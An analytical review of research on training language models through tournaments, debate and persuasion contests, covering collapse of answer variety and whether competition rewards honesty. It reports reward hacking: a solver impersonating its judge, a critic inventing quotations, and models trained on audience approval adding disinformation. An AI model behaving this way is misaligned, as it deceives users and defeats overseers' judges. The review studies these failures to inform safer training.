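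Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were right 99.1% of the time on the three easier levels, but their average variety score was only 0.232, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.570, although it solved only 27% of its prompts. Asking a model the same problem again added little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct graph colorings for each of 128 problems, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. These figures don't show why the leading models' answers vary so little, since there are no earlier versions of the models to compare them with.

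An automatic check supplied the rewards in the training experiments, so an AI judge's taste can't explain the narrowing. Every correct solution earned the same reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, explain how variety can disappear anyway. In STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers a and b changes at the rate

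d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) / (total probability of correct answers)

so whichever is already more common pulls further ahead. Under GRPO, the expected change in the ratio is about zero, but nothing holds it in place, and chance differences in which answers the policy samples can make it drift. DPO pushes the probabilities of preferred answers towards each other, though it may treat ten paraphrases as ten answers.

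Drift is hard to reverse because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. A solution with a probability of 2% appears in about 15% of groups of eight answers. If its probability falls to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

Tournaments could plausibly make drift worse. An automatic check favors none of eight equally good answers, but a tournament still ranks them, so even a judge that orders them at random would speed up the drift.

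### The same lighthouse

The narrowing is easy to see in stories, even though they have no list of correct solutions. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five short prompts such as "Write a story" to collect 20,000 stories from small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Per word of text, "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

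The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They measured how many of the stories in each stage's data contained at least one of the 11 words:

| Training stage | Stories in the data | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
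| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words become more common in the later stages, which fits the suspicion that preference training and reinforcement learning cause much of the narrowing. But even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, so the model didn't simply copy the proportions in its data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes models towards a few safe stories, but leave this for others to test.

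A developer can also lose variety before training starts. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority label for each pair of answers. This makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split in the data, and no later method can recover the difference.

### Rewarding variety directly

If neither equal rewards nor opponents protect variety, a developer can reward it directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes an earlier method, DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality by a measure of how much it differs from the others. A bizarre answer with a quality near zero therefore receives almost no reward.

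The paper's own method, MoDA, trains one policy to play six numbered roles. Each prompt goes to the policy six times, with an instruction such as "You are role 3", and the six answers compete to be different from each other. The reward is

reward = λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance − penalties

The two λ constants set the weight of each part. Distance is how far the answer's meaning is from that of the most similar of the other five answers. A small language model measures this by turning text into vectors. If five roles answer "navy" and one answers "teal", only "teal" earns a bonus for distance. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from five answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt, so it is lower on hard prompts. The penalties apply to long answers, broken formatting and answers in the wrong language,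 since a policy could otherwise look varied by switching to French.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the starting model, Qwen3-8B, gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. On the diversity benchmarks, the average distance between the trained model's answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, the best earlier method tested. DivPO runs DPO on answers that are both good and unusual. The trained model's accuracy on seven general benchmarks was also 10.3 points higher than the starting model's. If the user leaves out the role, the trained model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits questions like a person's date of birth.

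The increase in distance between answers is partly expected, because training rewarded almost the same measure. The count of blues is more convincing, though it comes from a single prompt. Neither result shows whether the answers cover the range of people's views, since six answers can be far apart in meaning and still leave out what a large minority thinks.

d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward alone and change what the policy practices. Their method, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution that the policy finds and keeps training on all of them equally, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. With a model of half a billion parameters, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries was 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, relative to Dr. GRPO's own rate, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. A stronger drift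 penalty also preserved variety, but on average it cost more accuracy for the same variety. Re:Max needs a program that can recognize when two solutions differ, so it would be hard to use for essays or advice.

### What game-playing populations did

The idea that competition produces variety comes partly from games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of agents. The main agents played against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents, playing more games against opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could specialize in one surprise attack, which the main agents then had to learn to defend against.

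Policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2017, applies a similar idea more formally. It keeps a population of strategies, computes the Nash mixture over them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock–paper–scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper. The Nash mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The Nash mixture of all three is to play each one a third of the time.

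Part of this applies to language models. A policy that faces several opponents is less able to specialize against one, which is consistent with the late drop in the Elo-Evolve run that ended up with a single opponent.

The variety in these games is across a population, so it does not carry over to Elo-Evolve, which trains one policy. The best reply to a varied pool can be a single answer. In the earlier cycle with uneven majorities, A wins most often against a pool that gives A, B and C equally often, so a policy that maximizes its win rate against that pool will always give A.

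Elo-Evolve's pool also lacks the features that kept the league varied. Its three opponents never learn, none targets the policy's weaknesses, and no earlier versions of the policy join the pool. All three are Qwen models, so their answers may be fairly similar. Using models from different companies might help, depending on the task. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining the answers of two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because the models had converged on different ones. But in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment, models from four organizations kept returning to the same lighthouse.

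StarCraft also differs in that its rules decide who wins, so an unusual strategy earns a reward if it works. An unusual answer earns one only if the judge rates it highly, so a judge that favors a narrow range of answers would remove variety that competing against opponents had encouraged.

### What the tournament studies measured

None of the main experiments on tournaments or opponent pools tests whether competition preserves variety. ArenaRL's main results are win rates, benchmark scores and the share of prompts with a valid answer. Tournament-GRPO's main results are quality scores and the resources used in training. Elo-Evolve reports win rates, ratings and MT-Bench scores. A policy could do well on all of these measures while giving the same travel plan to every user who makes the same request.

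The training settings give little reason to expect variety. Yang and colleagues set the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more answers, to zero. Zhang and colleagues sample most of each group at a temperature of 0.8 so that the tournament has different plans to compare, but the reward depends only on which plans win. They describe the policy's answers as becoming more alike as it improves, and ArenaRL's reward has no term to keep the answers varied.

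## Does winning a contest reward honesty or persuasion?

Contest rewards usually have no term for honesty either. An answer is rewarded for winning, and it can win fairly but still leave its reader worse off. Fixing judges' errors would not solve this, because a judge can choose a false answer without making an error. A shopper who picks the livelier of two product descriptions has accurately judged which one appeals more, even if that description is false.

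Some researchers expect competition to teach models to mislead. Supporters of debate, a contest in which models argue in front of a judge, expect it to favor the truth, because a rival gains by exposing a lie. Experiments support both views, and differences between the contests probably explain much of the disagreement.

### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source.

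For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. They saw only the two messages, not the source, so they could not check the claims.

One training method fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience chose and the reasoning the model wrote before it. A second method also trained the model to predict each audience member's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The win rates below are against the untrained model, so 50% means no gain.

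| Model and training | Sales win rate | Misrepresentation in pitches | Election win rate | Disinformation in statements | Posts win rate | Disinformation in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 0.91% | 50% | 5.70% | 50% | 1.66% |
| Qwen, choices | 50.1% | 1.43% | 52.4% | 6.97% | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% | 53.0% | 7.23% | 57.5% | 4.79% |
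| Llama, untrained | 50% | 2.28% | 50% | 5.08% | 50% | 7.78% |
| Llama, choices | 56.3% | 2.41% | 54.2% | 6.41% | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% | 54.9% | 6.41% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts rose too, but stayed below 2%.

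The clearest harm is in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, but disinformation in them fell.

The sales results are much weaker evidence of a trade-off. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but that is only about five more pitches in 1,024, roughly one standard error, and Qwen made almost no extra sales. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Qwen's win rate in sales reached 57.8%, while its misrepresentation rate stayed at about 1.2%, so the larger gain in sales came with a smaller increase in misrepresentation.

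The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that the abstract presents as a trade-off come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

The experiment with the second audience also shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. The untrained models were the same in both experiments, yet Qwen's starting rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other. Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%, a gap nearly as large as its apparent improvement. Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

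### What the AI checks could detect

This study defined disinformation narrowly, with GPT-4o flagging any message that contained numbers or quantitative claims not explicitly in the source. This check would miss an invented endorsement, and it might flag a correct total calculated from two figures in the source. The study defined misrepresentation more broadly, based on American consumer law. In El and Zou's example, a pitch for a watch case mentions its "soft and flexible silicone material", but the product description doesn't mention silicone.

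People checked each of GPT-4o's five tests on only 20 messages, ten positive and ten negative. Ten negative examples are far too few to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches, and those errors alone could account for Qwen's starting rate of 0.91%. A constant error rate wouldn't produce an increase after training, but a change in writing style might make GPT-4o flag pitches more often.

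El and Zou also tested whether the sales gains carried over to real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products, with one description in each pair from the untrained Llama and the other from the version trained on choices and comments. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though each person judged about 25 products.

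This is good evidence that the simulated audience was a fair stand-in for shoppers reading two pitches. It also means that using people instead of GPT-4o-mini would probably not have rewarded honesty more, since the human participants couldn't see the product information either. El and Zou suggest that real users might use outside knowledge to penalize fabrications, but their human test didn't measure this.

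### Writing for a search engine

Competition over rankings need not make a text less faithful to its source. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as web publishers competing to rank first in search results. In each game, five agents start with the same short document and search query. They rewrite their documents for 30 rounds, and after each round they learn only the search engine's ranking.

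The ranker is a search model that measures how closely a document's meaning matches the query. To create training data, Mordo and colleagues had five copies of a model compete, then paired the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked documents from one round of each game for DPO. In a simpler version, one model wrote five variants of a document without competition.

The best agent, based on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, won 60% of rounds against four rivals built on different models. The best rival won 11%, and chance would give 20%. Training on variants written without competition produced a win rate of only 29%, so training against rivals seems to have taught the agent something beyond the ranker's preferences. A Llama agent had no advantage over its best rival in the same setting.

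Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness by the share of a document's sentences that the original text supported, according to another model. They divided this by the original's own score, so that 1 means as faithful as the original. They tested the Mistral agent on documents from an earlier contest between students:

| Author | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.788 |
| Mistral 8B, untrained | 0.350 |
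| Mistral 8B, trained to rank highly | 0.408 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 0.785 |
| Gemma 2 27B, untrained | 0.936 |

The trained agent was much less faithful to the source than the students were, but the untrained agent was even less faithful. The trained agent was also more faithful than the untrained one in most rounds of the 30-round games. The low faithfulness scores seem to come from using a small model rather than from the training.

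Faithfulness wasn't part of the reward, so its slight improvement is probably a side effect. Ranking by meaning shouldn't particularly favor invented details, though a shopper may well find them appealing. The faithfulness measure also can't distinguish false additions from true ones, because it penalizes the agent for adding correct facts that weren't in the original. On average, 2.73 of three human annotators judged the trained agent's first-round documents relevant to the query, compared with 1.83 for an untrained agent's.

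### Giving the other side a hearing

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models by having them debate each other in front of a judge. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument might still recognize it once a rival points it out.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this on multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on their own debates. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

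Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, without the researchers using the correct answers as a reward. They also trained a "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent. It became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. Accuracy averaged over all stages of training shows where debate's advantage came from:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
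|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate therefore came from hearing a case for each answer. The debaters' replies added little, since debates with one round of speeches, and so no replies, were as accurate as debates with two.

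Debaters, who trained against an opponent, also seem to have learned to produce evidence, while consultants, who had no opponent, learned what persuaded one particular judge. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. The researchers also tried a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

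The judge became more accurate because training helped the copy of the model defending the correct answer more than the copy defending the wrong one. This doesn't show that debate makes a model honest, because in every debate training also rewarded one copy for defending a wrong answer well. A developer could use such debates to obtain better labels, but would have less reason to release the debater.

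### Training a writer against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The same model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which responded to it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

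Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when a program checked the final answers during training, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

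The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But some of that lasting accuracy may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline run at the same pace would show how much the critic contributed.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, with no critic. The policy exploited this reward faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions, even with the number of judgments matched. They think that pairwise comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge liked. The experiment was preliminary, but it compared the two methods using the same judge, which the tournament studies did not do. Its result counts against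 tournaments, because seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one was not enough to protect the judge from exploitation.

The critic had its own ways of cheating. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. One prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely confirmed them and behaved the same way as a critic told to argue against the solver. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question.

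Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak. It raised accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge and no reply, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, adding a reply made no difference.

In a further test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although one trained only to classify solutions learned to do that well. Persuading a weaker judge of the truth evidently takes different skills from knowing it.

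### When debate doesn't help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates without training the debaters, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Judges also differ in how well they use a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusts for what each judge believed beforehand, since a judge that already knew the answer can make a debate look useful. Before that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If the overall finding in the paper's title holds up, the cheap judges that developers prefer for training may benefit least from debate.

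*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a failure with a more elaborate game. A "prover" splits a claim into smaller claims, an "estimator" gives each one a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to break down further. The design is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a part of the argument that nobody can check. Honest play wins in theory, but in training the models settled on uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

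Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. However, their models had only a billion parameters and may have been too weak to play the game at all. Guan and Hou's explanation would be convincing only if larger models failed in the same way.

### Human approval rewards persuasion too

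These problems also arise with human judges. Wen et al. found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing to people. Kenton et al. and Arnesen et al. both cite this result as a reason to study debate.

The cause is the same as in the sales experiment. Suppose a policy is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so average approval is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 50% of them, average approval rises to 70%, which looks like an improvement to the developer even though the policy is still right only half the time.

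A label records what a person preferred given what they knew at the time. Someone who chose a watch case because it was silicone would presumably change their mind on learning that it wasn't. This limits the argument that human labels are the most direct evidence of what people want when a choice depends on facts.

### What would make lying a losing strategy

Whether a false claim pays depends on how often somebody exposes it. Let p be the probability of exposure. Lying raises a policy's chance of winning if

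(1 − p) × gain when nobody notices > p × loss when somebody does

Suppose an invented detail raises the chance of winning by six percentage points if it goes unnoticed and lowers it by 30 if it is caught. Lying then reduces the overall chance of winning once the probability of being caught exceeds one in six. A judge doesn't have to catch every falsehood to discourage lying, but in El and Zou's experiment the audience had almost no chance of catching any.

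Access to the facts is therefore the first thing to fix, and often the easiest. El and Zou could have shown their audience the product description. All their experiments took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor, so somebody could easily run that version. ArenaRL's judge already reads the agent's searches and tool results, which should make an invented train time easier to spot than in the finished travel plan alone.

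A rival helps if it can respond to what the other side wrote. The answers in ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO never refer to each other, and Elo-Evolve's opponents wrote theirs before training began. In all three methods, the answers compete without responding to each other, much like El and Zou's two sales pitches. Adding a critic would make training slower and more complicated. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the critic would also have to learn alongside the policy, since fixed critics did no better than having none.

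Researchers have tested penalties for falsehood the least. Mordo and colleagues plan to reward faithfulness as well as rank, which would also be worth trying for travel plans and research reports. But the model that measures faithfulness would become another judge that the policy could exploit.

Any penalty should also apply to the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' game, a critic that honestly confirms a correct solution can expect a reward close to zero. If it invents an error instead, it gets zero at worst and may win a few votes. The critic therefore has nothing to lose by lying, even if it is told to be honest.
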